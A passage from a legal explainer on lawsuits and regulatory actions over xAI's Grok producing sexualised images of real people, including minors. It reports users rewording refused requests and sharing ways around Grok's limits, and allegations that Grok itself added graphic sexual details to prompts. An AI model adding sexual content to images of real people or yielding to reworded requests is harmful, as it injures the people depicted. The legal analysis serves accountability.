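| Taddeo-Waite v. X | November 2025 | Blue links between the buttons | Texas |
| St. Clair v. xAI | June 2026 | Conceded seeing the terms | Texas |
| Skaggs v. xAI | August 2026 | Faint notices on Grok's pages | California |
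| Rose v. xAI | October 2026 | Faint notice on Grok's sign-up page | No forced arbitration |

X has done better than xAI because it gave users clearer notice or because the plaintiffs admitted seeing the terms. Small differences in page design can decide these cases.

The rulings could also help Harwood. He may have seen much the same page as Skaggs, who signed up about three months before Harwood's alleged uploads began. If he never agreed to the terms, neither the rules nor the indemnification clause would bind him. xAI would also struggle to keep him in a Texas court, which normally has no authority over a South Carolina resident without ties to Texas. O'Connor does not have to follow the California rulings, and xAI may have evidence that Harwood read the terms. Even so, xAI may have to work to prove that a contract existed, which is usually easy in such cases.

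The 2025 clause that PPC Land quotes requires disputes to go to courts in Tarrant County, which contains Fort Worth. xAI instead sued Harwood in Wichita Falls, in Wichita County. The version that took effect in April 2026 allows this, but his alleged uploads had ended by then. Unless an intermediate version also allowed it, xAI broke its own clause by suing him there.

### The women's class action

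In the women's class action in San José, xAI relied on X's updated terms. Three of the four plaintiffs used X. According to KQED, xAI said each of the three had clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about the update and had kept using X through June, which the terms treat as consent. xAI also said three judges in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause.

The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that xAI had not shown that anyone agreed to the terms. It had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which one each plaintiff saw. One plaintiff had opened his account in 2009, under terms that did not bind users to later revisions. The lawyers also objected that the company had revised the terms during the lawsuit.

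That last objection is a good one, because the first plaintiff had sued in January and it would be odd if dismissing a notice on a phone could move a pending case to another state. However, X's clause already named Texas courts before the images appeared, so xAI did not depend entirely on the new version.

The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to have used X, was a bigger obstacle. Sending the other three to Texas would have split the case or forced her to follow them under a contract she had apparently never accepted.

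xAI also wanted the case paused during related criminal proceedings. Federal law requires this for some civil suits over harm to a child, so that the civil case does not interfere with the prosecution.

Judge P. Casey Pitts refused both requests on 28 September, Law360 reported. Public summaries of the ruling do not give his reasons. He may have kept the case together in California because of the fourth plaintiff, or he may have found that the other three had not agreed to the clause.

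The plaintiffs had already won a dispute over whether they could sue under pseudonyms. Federal courts normally require people to use their real names, but judges make exceptions when the danger to a plaintiff outweighs the public's interest and any unfairness to the other side. On 30 July the court let these plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms because it found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

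The order mainly keeps the plaintiffs' names from the public. xAI evidently knows who the X users among them are, since it described what each had clicked. Publishing the names would therefore have done little for its defence and could have exposed the plaintiffs to more abuse. If the case had moved to Texas, a judge there could have reconsidered the order.

### Why Wichita Falls?

The Northern District of Texas assigns cases by the division where they are filed, and some divisions have only one judge, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wrote in a letter published by Senate Democrats (2023) that cases filed in Wichita Falls always went to O'Connor. xAI's suits against St. Clair and Harwood both went to O'Connor.

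The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-347* (2022) gave O'Connor 45% of Fort Worth's civil cases by random draw from January 2023. If that share still applies, xAI had a 45% chance of getting him in Fort Worth, compared with near certainty in Wichita Falls.

Companies ordinarily use forum-selection clauses because they like to decide in advance where they will face lawsuits. David Taylor, who teaches contract law at Southern Methodist University, said in KERA News' *Want to sue X?* (2024) that such clauses are common and legal as long as the forum is reasonable. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced one printed on a cruise ticket, even though the passengers had no chance to negotiate it. But Carnival had chosen courts in Florida, where it was based, whereas X has its headquarters in Bastrop, outside the Northern District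 and more than 200 miles from Fort Worth.

Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara law professor, told KQED that X was doing "a form of judge shopping". Nolan reported that Republican presidents had appointed ten of the district's eleven active judges, and that neither Musk nor X had explained the choice. Critics also point to the shares in Tesla, another Musk company, that O'Connor listed in his 2023 financial disclosure. Tesla is not a party to these suits. O'Connor has sometimes refused to step aside from cases involving X, but he did step aside at least once after his shareholdings drew scrutiny.

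Law professor John Coyle considered both readings in *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause*, on Transnational Litigation Blog. He argued that a court should refuse to enforce the clause if X chose the district to get sympathetic judges. But he thought X would never admit this, and that courts should accept any plausible innocent reason, such as having lawyers in Dallas. Otherwise judges in one state would have to decide whether judges in another were biased, which he thought would damage the legal system. His test would let a company choose a district for its judges as long as it could offer a plausible innocent reason.

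The newer terms are harder to excuse. In 2024, X's clause named the whole Northern District of Texas for federal suits. The version recorded by ConductAtlas (2026) names only courts in Wichita County or Tarrant County, which excludes Dallas, so having lawyers in Dallas would hardly explain the choice. xAI also added Wichita County to its own terms.

One innocent reason for giving O'Connor the Wichita Falls cases is to limit travel. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued that random assignment would make judges and their staff travel regularly to remote courts. But Schumer noted that the divisions exist to spare local people long journeys, and neither St. Clair nor Harwood lives anywhere near Wichita Falls. O'Connor is now the district's chief judge, and Schumer said the chief judge could change how the district assigns cases.

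There is fairly strong evidence that xAI chose its judge deliberately, but much less that the choice has helped it, because there are no reports that O'Connor has ruled on the substance of either suit. In 2024 he let X's case against Media Matters proceed towards trial (Hetzner, 2024, *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock rules Elon Musk can take media*), but judges often let cases survive at that stage.

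People who sue xAI may be able to avoid that judge even if the company's forum-selection clause binds them. The April 2026 version still allows federal suits anywhere in the Northern District of Texas, so a plaintiff could file in Dallas, where several judges share the cases.

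## Does US law hold the user, the developer or both liable for an AI-generated image?

US law can hold both liable. A user who knowingly makes and shares a sexual image of a real child commits a federal crime, and the child can sue him. The law on developers is much less settled. A victim who sues a developer must overcome Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content, and prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective. Several trial judges have let suits over AI output go ahead, but the reported rulings in the Grok cases concern other questions.

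### What the user faces

Under federal law, a picture is CSAM if someone "created, adapted, or modified" it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the conduct happened. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic sexual images of children who do not exist, but it did not rule on altered photographs of real children. Federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Texas, have since upheld the rule on altered photographs.

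The definition leaves out many of the pictures that caused the January scandal. A picture edited to put a child in swimwear usually does not show "sexually explicit conduct", though a court can find that it does if the picture focuses on the child's genitals.

Most states have similar laws, and the known charges against both Harwood and Bloodworth are state charges. The main federal laws are these:

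| Law | What it covers | What the user faces |
|---|---|---|
| Federal CSAM law | Distributing or receiving CSAM | 5 to 20 years in prison |
| Federal CSAM law | Possessing CSAM | Up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is under 12 |
| Federal CSAM law | Altering a picture of an identifiable child in order to distribute it | Up to 15 years |
| Masha's Law (18 U.S.C. 2255) | Civil suits by victims of certain CSAM crimes | Actual losses or $150,000, plus the victim's legal fees |
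| Take It Down Act (2025) | Publishing a realistic intimate deepfake without consent | Up to 2 years in prison, or 3 if it shows a minor |
| DEFIANCE Act (a bill in early 2026) | Civil suits over sexually explicit deepfakes | $150,000 to $250,000 |

Masha's Law gives a victim a strong claim against a user. Most courts do not require a criminal conviction first, and in 2022 Congress abolished the deadline for suing. The user typed the request and saw the result, so a victim should have little trouble proving that the user knew what he was making.

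Adults have less protection than children. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake but not to create one, so a user who keeps the picture private does not break it. The fake must also look authentic and show nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most bikini edits. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* points out that the Act gives victims no damages. The Act does require platforms to have a removal process, and since May 2026 they have had 48 hours to act on a valid request.

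The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly make, share or solicit such deepfakes. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, and it was still pending in the House when Baldocchi wrote early that year. The Senate had also passed a version in 2024, but the House never voted on it.

### Did xAI help create the image?

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law also overrides state laws that conflict with it, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025). This matters because most of the victims' claims against xAI rest on state law.

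Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for its own content. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026) asks whether an AI system's output is third-party content or the provider's own. It can be both, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

Since a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the federal appeals court for California has asked whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Suppose a user gives Grok an ordinary, lawful photograph of a woman and asks for a sexual version. The user supplied the photograph and the request, but Grok generated the sexual content that makes the finished picture unlawful, so xAI looks like a co-creator under this test.

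xAI's best answer is that the user chose both the victim and the sexual content, while Grok applied the same general ability that it uses to edit a landscape. Courts have often protected services whose neutral features a wrongdoer put to bad use.

Whether Section 230 protects a company may depend on whether its AI helped create the content. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two rulings that a California judge issued on 24 March 2026, both about fraudulent advertisements for penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, investors complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the text and images, and he refused to apply Section 230. He wrote that the scammers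 had inspired the wording but that it was "still the creation of Meta".

This reasoning fits Grok closely. If anything, victims of Grok images have a stronger argument. Meta's tool allegedly embellished a fraud that scammers had already devised, whereas a Grok edit can turn an innocent photograph into an illegal picture in one step.

*Bouck* is a limited precedent. The judge assumed that the investors' allegations were true, and his decision does not bind other courts, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note. The investors also lost in June, because arguing that Meta made the false statements had turned their case into one about securities fraud, which federal law does not let them bring under state law. That rule does not affect the Grok plaintiffs, who bought no shares.

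Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a trial court in the same district held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because software that removes a post adds nothing to it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges are growing more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company seeks an early dismissal.

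Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions, but courts have generally refused to extend that exception to civil suits based on the same crimes. A civil claim against xAI under Masha's Law therefore has to overcome Section 230 as well. But in 2025, the federal appeals court for California let victims sue Twitter over an alleged delay in reporting CSAM that the company knew about, because the duty to report does not depend on treating the company as a publisher.

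### Negligence and design defect

Even if Section 230 does not protect xAI, the victims must still prove their case. To win in negligence, they must show that xAI owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused them harm.

The dispute over duty will probably be about whether xAI had to control its users. A company normally has no duty to control strangers, and OpenAI relies on this rule in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker for xAI because Grok itself produces the harmful image, whereas the gunman committed his crime away from ChatGPT. In *Bouck*, the judge let the negligence claim proceed because Meta had allegedly done more than stand by while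 others committed fraud.

To decide whether xAI took enough care, a jury would compare its safeguards with what other companies did and what xAI knew at the time. Warnings and precautions can defeat the claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the company had worked hard to reduce errors, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. xAI can similarly point to Grok's refusals and its own reports to NCMEC. The court also relied on disclaimers telling readers not to take ChatGPT's statements as fact. That reasoning helps xAI less, because labeling a sexual picture as fake does little for the person in it.

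The test for a design defect depends on the state:

- **California:** The victim can show that Grok was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can also show that its design caused her harm, and xAI must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.
- **New York:** The victim must prove that the product was not reasonably safe and that the defect was a substantial factor in her injury. The jury weighs the product's usefulness against its danger.
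- **Texas:** The victim must prove that a safer alternative design existed. It must have been feasible, and it must have significantly reduced the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness.

St. Clair sued on the New York theory, but a judge has since transferred her case to Texas. If Texas law now applies, she has to prove something that New York courts weigh as only one factor.

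xAI may have supplied some of that proof. In its suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, an xAI declaration describes the relevant part of Grok Imagine as an image-editing feature that it can switch off selectively, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). That suggests a safer design was technically feasible. xAI can reply that switching off a popular editing feature would make Grok less useful to people who do nothing wrong. A narrower alternative, such as refusing sexual edits of photographs of real people, would be harder to attack on that ground.

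X announced restrictions of this kind on 14 January. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, because allowing this would discourage repairs. But if the company disputes that the change was possible, the plaintiff can use the repair to show that it was.

The victims can make their argument about foreseeable misuse in all three states. xAI's terms forbid users to digitally undress real people, which suggests the company foresaw that some would try. xAI could fairly answer that the rule is also a precaution and should not count against it.

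Product-liability law poses two other obstacles for the victims because it developed around physical goods and physical injuries. xAI may argue that a chatbot is a service, and these plaintiffs mostly claim distress, invasion of privacy and damage to their reputation. Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely emotional harm in negligence cases, though they make exceptions where serious distress was an obvious result.

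### Is Grok a neutral tool?

xAI says that the user controls Grok, and it defends itself abroad in much the same way. In a London case brought by a member of parliament, it argued in October that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". She replied that the company admits it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from its own account, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

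The alleged rewriting is the part of her reply most damaging to xAI. Image generators often expand a short request before producing an image. If Grok's software added sexual details that a user had not asked for, xAI could hardly attribute them to him. But her account is one side's summary of xAI's defence, and the rewriting may not have affected every image.

Three comparisons help to test the neutral-tool argument.

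Courts do not hold a camera maker liable for what its customers photograph, but Grok differs from a camera in two ways. xAI receives every request and can refuse it, whereas a camera maker never learns what its customers photograph and cannot stop them. Grok also adds things that were never there, while a camera records what is in front of it. The comparison works better for a model that people download and run at home, such as Stable Diffusion, although its maker still chose the training data.

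Section 230 was written for companies that host what other people upload, as X does when a user posts a finished picture. In September 2026 a California judge used it to dismiss claims that Google had allowed scam apps written by other people into its store, though the plaintiffs may revise their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Grok, by contrast, makes the picture itself. The comparison to a host does fit if a user later saves a Grok image and posts it from his own account.

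An artist who paints a sexual picture of a real child from a customer's photograph is not excused because the customer asked for it. The artist makes the picture and could have refused, and the same is true of Grok. But the artist knows what he is painting, while xAI's staff may never see the image. The software itself cannot be the guilty party. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for California held that under the hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt's *Negligence* notes that the hard part is working out which person.

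Of the three comparisons, the artist is the closest for negligence and design defect claims, because a victim does not have to show that anyone at xAI knew about her picture. The comparison is poor for CSAM crimes and Masha's Law, which require knowledge.

xAI may not be able to rely on ignorance entirely. Meta argued in *Bouck* that only software had reviewed the advertisements, and the judge answered that a company cannot hand the first check to a program and then claim it had no idea what was going on. Goldman's blog criticises him for dealing superficially with the question of when a machine "knows" something. The criticism is fair, particularly since xAI's filters process so many requests. A stronger case would be one in which a filter flagged an account, somebody at xAI saw the alert, and Grok continued to make images for that user.

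The neutral-tool argument also creates a problem for xAI. The company told the Minnesota court that Grok's output consists of "images and videos that users create". The state replied that xAI then has no speech of its own for the First Amendment to protect. If xAI instead claimed the images as its own expression, it would undermine its defence under Section 230. The state has a similar problem, because xAI could quote its argument that Grok merely helps users to make content against the victims in California, although that argument would not bind them.

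### What courts have decided so far

The main rulings reported in the Grok cases up to autumn 2026 do not decide whether xAI is liable. The September ruling in the women's class action kept the case in California, and the June ruling against St. Clair was about where she could sue. The Minnesota judge refused on 4 September to suspend the state's law because xAI had not shown that it faced immediate and irreparable harm, and the public interest strongly favoured keeping it in force. He did not decide the free-speech question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

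Section 230 could become the main issue in the California cases, as *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) predicted when the Tennessee girls sued. In August, the federal appeals court for California held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal if a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. If that happened to xAI, it would now probably have to hand over internal records about its safeguards and might have to go through a trial before it could appeal.

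That gives victims more power to obtain a settlement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Deeplinks, 2026) that small websites will also face long, expensive cases over what their users post. This objection is strongest for sites that only host posts. A company whose model made the image has a weaker argument for early dismissal.

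Courts have mostly allowed other lawsuits over generative AI to proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character Technologies and Google after her teenage son became obsessed with a chatbot and died by suicide. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit in May 2025, finding that the companies had not shown at that early stage that free-speech law barred it. She also treated the chatbot app as a product under product liability law, which is the part of the ruling that helps Grok's victims most. The case settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective, and the judge did not analyze Section 230 in detail.

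In July 2026 another judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over allegedly false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). OpenAI's request to dismiss the Florida State University case was pending when Law360 reported on it in September. In *Walters*, which went further than any of these cases, the judge ruled on the evidence and the developer won.

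The early rulings therefore show only that such suits can proceed, not that they succeed. *Garcia* and *Walters* also concerned text rather than images. A suit over an altered photograph of a real person should be easier for the plaintiff in one respect, because the company cannot argue that the victim misunderstood the image.

### Why a user's guilt does not clear the developer

One injury can have several legal causes. If a user deliberately makes an illegal image with a carelessly designed tool, a court can hold the user liable for making it and the developer liable for the design, then decide how they share the loss.

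A company can sometimes avoid liability for harm its carelessness contributed to if someone else caused the harm through a deliberate crime. This defense usually fails if the company was careless because it didn't guard against that kind of crime. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground, for example, can still be liable when another person fires it. If the victims are right that xAI should have expected people to use Grok to undress strangers in photos, a user's decision to do so would not relieve the company of liability.

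Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX told investors that third parties "have in the past used, and may in the future use" its AI for improper purposes, including spreading illegal content. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes the passage and adds that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits, including those over Grok. The warning dates from the spring of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what xAI expected when Harwood allegedly began in December 2025. Setting money aside is also not an admission of liability.

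xAI's liability depends more on how a user got past its safeguards than on whether he is guilty. If he had stolen an employee's password and switched off the filters, xAI could plausibly argue that no reasonable design would have stopped him. But any developer should expect users to reword refused requests, as Harwood allegedly did, and should test for it. Even then, xAI would not automatically be liable, because no filter is perfect and a jury could find its safeguards reasonable.

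A user's conviction could help victims' claims against xAI, because the evidence behind it might show that the pictures were illegal and that Grok made them. The conviction would not bind xAI, which is not a party to the criminal cases. xAI could still be liable after an acquittal, since the jury might have acquitted only because it doubted that the defendant was the person using the account.

Some victims also cannot identify a user to sue. A policy adviser at RAINN, a US organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota lawmakers that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

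## What are governments, and courts abroad, demanding of xAI?

Most governments and courts want xAI and its sister company X to stop Grok from making sexual images of real people, whoever types the request. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks in January 2026, and a Dutch court ordered in March that Grok stop making such images. Virginia and Oregon sued in November, Minnesota has passed a ban that an appeals court has put on hold, and a British member of parliament wants damages. xAI usually answers that it has tightened its safeguards and that the people who get around them are to blame.

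Several of the cases abroad are formally against X's Irish company, not xAI. SpaceX owns both, but which parts of Grok a regulator can act on depends on which company the case is against.

### California's letter

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January 2026, the day X announced its blocks on editing images of real people. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, demanding that it stop making and spreading non-consensual sexual images and CSAM. He gave the company five days to show what steps it had taken. Bonta relied on state laws against deepfake pornography, CSAM and unfair business practices.

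Such a letter is only a warning, and ignoring it would not have put xAI in contempt of court. But if California sues over images that Grok made after 16 January, the state can use the letter to prove that xAI knew of the problem.

### Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the subsidiary that makes Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Both sued under consumer-protection law, which lets a state penalise a business for deceiving the public. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, called the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature" and alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok.

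Virginia alleges that Musk's companies deceived consumers by telling them that safeguards were in place and enforced. It challenges X's January announcement about edits of real people in revealing clothes because users could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website. The state also alleges that users openly shared ways around Grok's limits and that the companies were slow to close the gaps.

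Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, an injunction, and whatever the companies earned from the alleged violations. Oregon makes a similar request. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each misleading statement, ten statements would bring $25,000 in penalties, a negligible sum for SpaceX. If it instead counted each Virginian who saw them, and 100,000 did, the penalties would be $250 million.

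Using consumer law is clever because the states don't have to prove who made any particular picture or that Grok is a defective product, and the company itself made the statements about its safeguards. xAI's better defence is that X's announcement concerned the Grok account on X, so it may have been true of that account even while the app still made such pictures. But few readers would have known the difference, and consumer law cases generally depend on the impression an ordinary person would get.

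Most of the evidence described so far is old. Rankin notes that both states draw heavily on news reports. Virginia also quotes the same "assume good intent" instructions as the victims' lawyers, who have not shown that the instructions applied to the image generator. Internal records would help the states more, and the states can demand them if the suits aren't dismissed.

The company replied under its newest name, SpaceXSI. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to make such material should be prosecuted. Its reply did not address the charge that it misled consumers. As of early December, the two suits were less than two weeks old.

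### Minnesota's ban on nudify tools

Minnesota passed a law that forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users make realistic images showing an intimate part of an identifiable person if the original picture did not, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). No other state had such a ban. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Only one of the 198 lawmakers who voted opposed the law.

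The governor signed the law on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July, writing that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) made the same point in its headline, asking why xAI waited three months to sue if the law was so urgent.

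Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, thought the judge's reasoning odd because challengers often sue at the last minute, and a company that may owe $500,000 for every "access, download, or use" has good reason to worry on the first day. He is right on both points, but xAI had known the date since May. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office pointed to opponents of a state ban on prediction markets, due to start on the same day, who brought three suits between 19 May and 3 June, early enough for the court to hear them before August.

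Frank refused a longer injunction on 4 September for much the same reason. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as adding that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images.

By then, xAI told the court, it had disabled Grok's "nudification" capability for users in Minnesota, and moderation of their image-editing requests had risen by more than 10% (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). If the state's law led Grok to block more requests, Grok was presumably still allowing some edits in Wisconsin that it refused in Minnesota. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim to the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. But the figure does not show what the extra blocked requests were for.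 Many may have been harmless, and xAI's complaint about the law is that it leads Grok to block harmless requests.

#### Is the law too broad?

As written, the ban probably covers a picture in which Grok has replaced a man's suit with swimming trunks. The lawmakers took their definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast, and doesn't distinguish men from women.

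The law also has no exception for consent. Techdirt notes that it could cover someone who edits a photograph of themselves and likes the result. Masnick points out that when Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld an earlier law on sharing intimate images, it set out what such a law needs to survive a free-speech challenge. He thinks the lawmakers ignored that guidance.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota backed an earlier version of the bill in February but later opposed the final one. It accepts that victims need a remedy but says the law fails to balance that need against free speech. Its objection carries more weight than xAI's because the group has no image generator to protect, but it came after the vote, when it was less useful.

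The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responds that xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it. To win such a challenge, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its legitimate ones, and the office says xAI has not come close to showing this.

xAI's other objection is that the law holds it strictly liable, with no "safe harbor", so that it could owe the penalty even if a determined user defeated good safeguards. This is the same picture of the user that it paints in the Harwood case. It is a serious point about fairness, but legislatures do sometimes make companies pay for harm without proof of fault, usually because the company is best placed to prevent it. Lawmakers could meet the other objections by narrowing the definition and exempting consensual edits, and neither change would help a company whose tool undressed strangers.

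On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. The decision was a surprise because the state had cited a 2026 ruling in which the same court said that even people with strong free-speech claims must separately prove irreparable harm. The order suggests that the judges saw some merit in xAI's case, but it does not settle whether the law is constitutional. No later ruling had been reported by early December, so Minnesota still could not enforce its ban.

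### Ofcom's investigation in Britain

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and CSAM, and remove such material swiftly once X knows about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

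X first responded by blaming users. When the BBC asked about Ofcom's investigation, X referred it to a warning its safety account had posted in early January, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). By 15 January, X had also told Ofcom that it had added measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images. Ofcom welcomed the measures but continued its investigation.

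On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, works as a search service or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom can therefore ask X about pictures that the Grok account posted publicly, but it has little power over what people make privately in Grok's own app. The British data-protection regulator has opened a parallel investigation that does include xAI.

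In February and March Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with accounts its researchers controlled. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts not verified as adult could in some circumstances reach pornography behind X's age gates, and X fixed this at once. Ofcom said the flaw was not directly related to Grok. After nine months it had not reached even a provisional finding on the images that started the case, but it promised another update before the end of the year.

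That is slow for what Ofcom treated as an emergency, partly because of the Act. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or to make payment firms and advertisers drop it, but at present only while the breach continues. Such an order became much harder to get once X announced new measures. Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at Ofcom, conceded in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that going through the courts does not allow "particularly speedy action". Griffiths suggested a new power to order interim steps in urgent cases.

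### The European Union and Ireland

The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce serious risks that their services create, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. X pointed to the restrictions it had already announced.

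Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance, found that none of its three annual risk reports mentions Grok. One of them rates the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X had to assess it. The omission looks very hard to defend. X can say that its edit button arrived only in December 2025, after those reports, but Grok had been making images on X since August 2024, and the Act also requires an assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to worsen such risks.

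Vergnolle also describes at least 23,000 of the January images as CSAM, but that figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children, a broader category.

The Commission had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, and she doubts that adding new rules is better than enforcing the old ones. Her doubt is reasonable for X. But the duties she relies on apply to large platforms, while the new ban applies to AI systems, so it should also cover Grok's separate app and website, where xAI was slowest to impose restrictions.

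Ireland's Data Protection Commission started an inquiry on 17 February. It supervises X for the whole EU because X's European company is in Dublin. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's personal data to make such images, whether it designed the service to protect that data, and whether it assessed the risks first. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover. Inquiries of this size have often taken the Irish regulator two years or more.

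French prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. That would be difficult to prove from a few jokes about bikinis.

### Indonesia, Malaysia and the Netherlands

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had already sent notices to X and xAI, and that the companies' replies showed they were relying mainly on users to report bad content instead of dealing with how the tool worked. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised safeguards.

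Rankin presents the limit on non-paying users as a response to the blocks, but it came a day or two before them. The wider restrictions of 14 January came after the blocks, which may have helped bring them about, along with pressure from Britain, California and others. A government that can block a service overnight can act much sooner than a regulator that needs a year to reach a finding, but a block also cuts off everyone who was using the service lawfully.

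The Amsterdam district court ruled quickly after Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, asked it for urgent relief. On 26 March the court ordered xAI to stop making and spreading sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay 100,000 euros for each day it failed to comply. xAI's lawyers had argued that no provider can rule out all abuse, and that the company should not be penalised for what malicious users do.

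xAI lost the clearest test so far of the argument it makes against Harwood and Bloodworth, though the court's order is provisional and a full trial could end differently. The daily penalty also gives xAI a more immediate reason to comply than a fine that may come in two years, because at this rate a month of disobedience costs three million euros.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, filed a claim against xAI at the High Court on 3 June 2026 over sexualised images of her that users allegedly made with Grok in January. She is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data-protection law, according to *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026). She wants damages, a formal acknowledgement that what happened was unlawful, and an order that xAI comply with British law.

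At a hearing in July, she asked for an order to stop Grok from generating sexualised images, and her side said the chatbot had added abusive content of its own. These details come from headlines collected in Byoviral's *Fake sex images of MP are 'gross violation', court told*, an automated news digest that recorded no outcome. The case was ongoing in October, when xAI denied liability, arguing that users had written the prompts.

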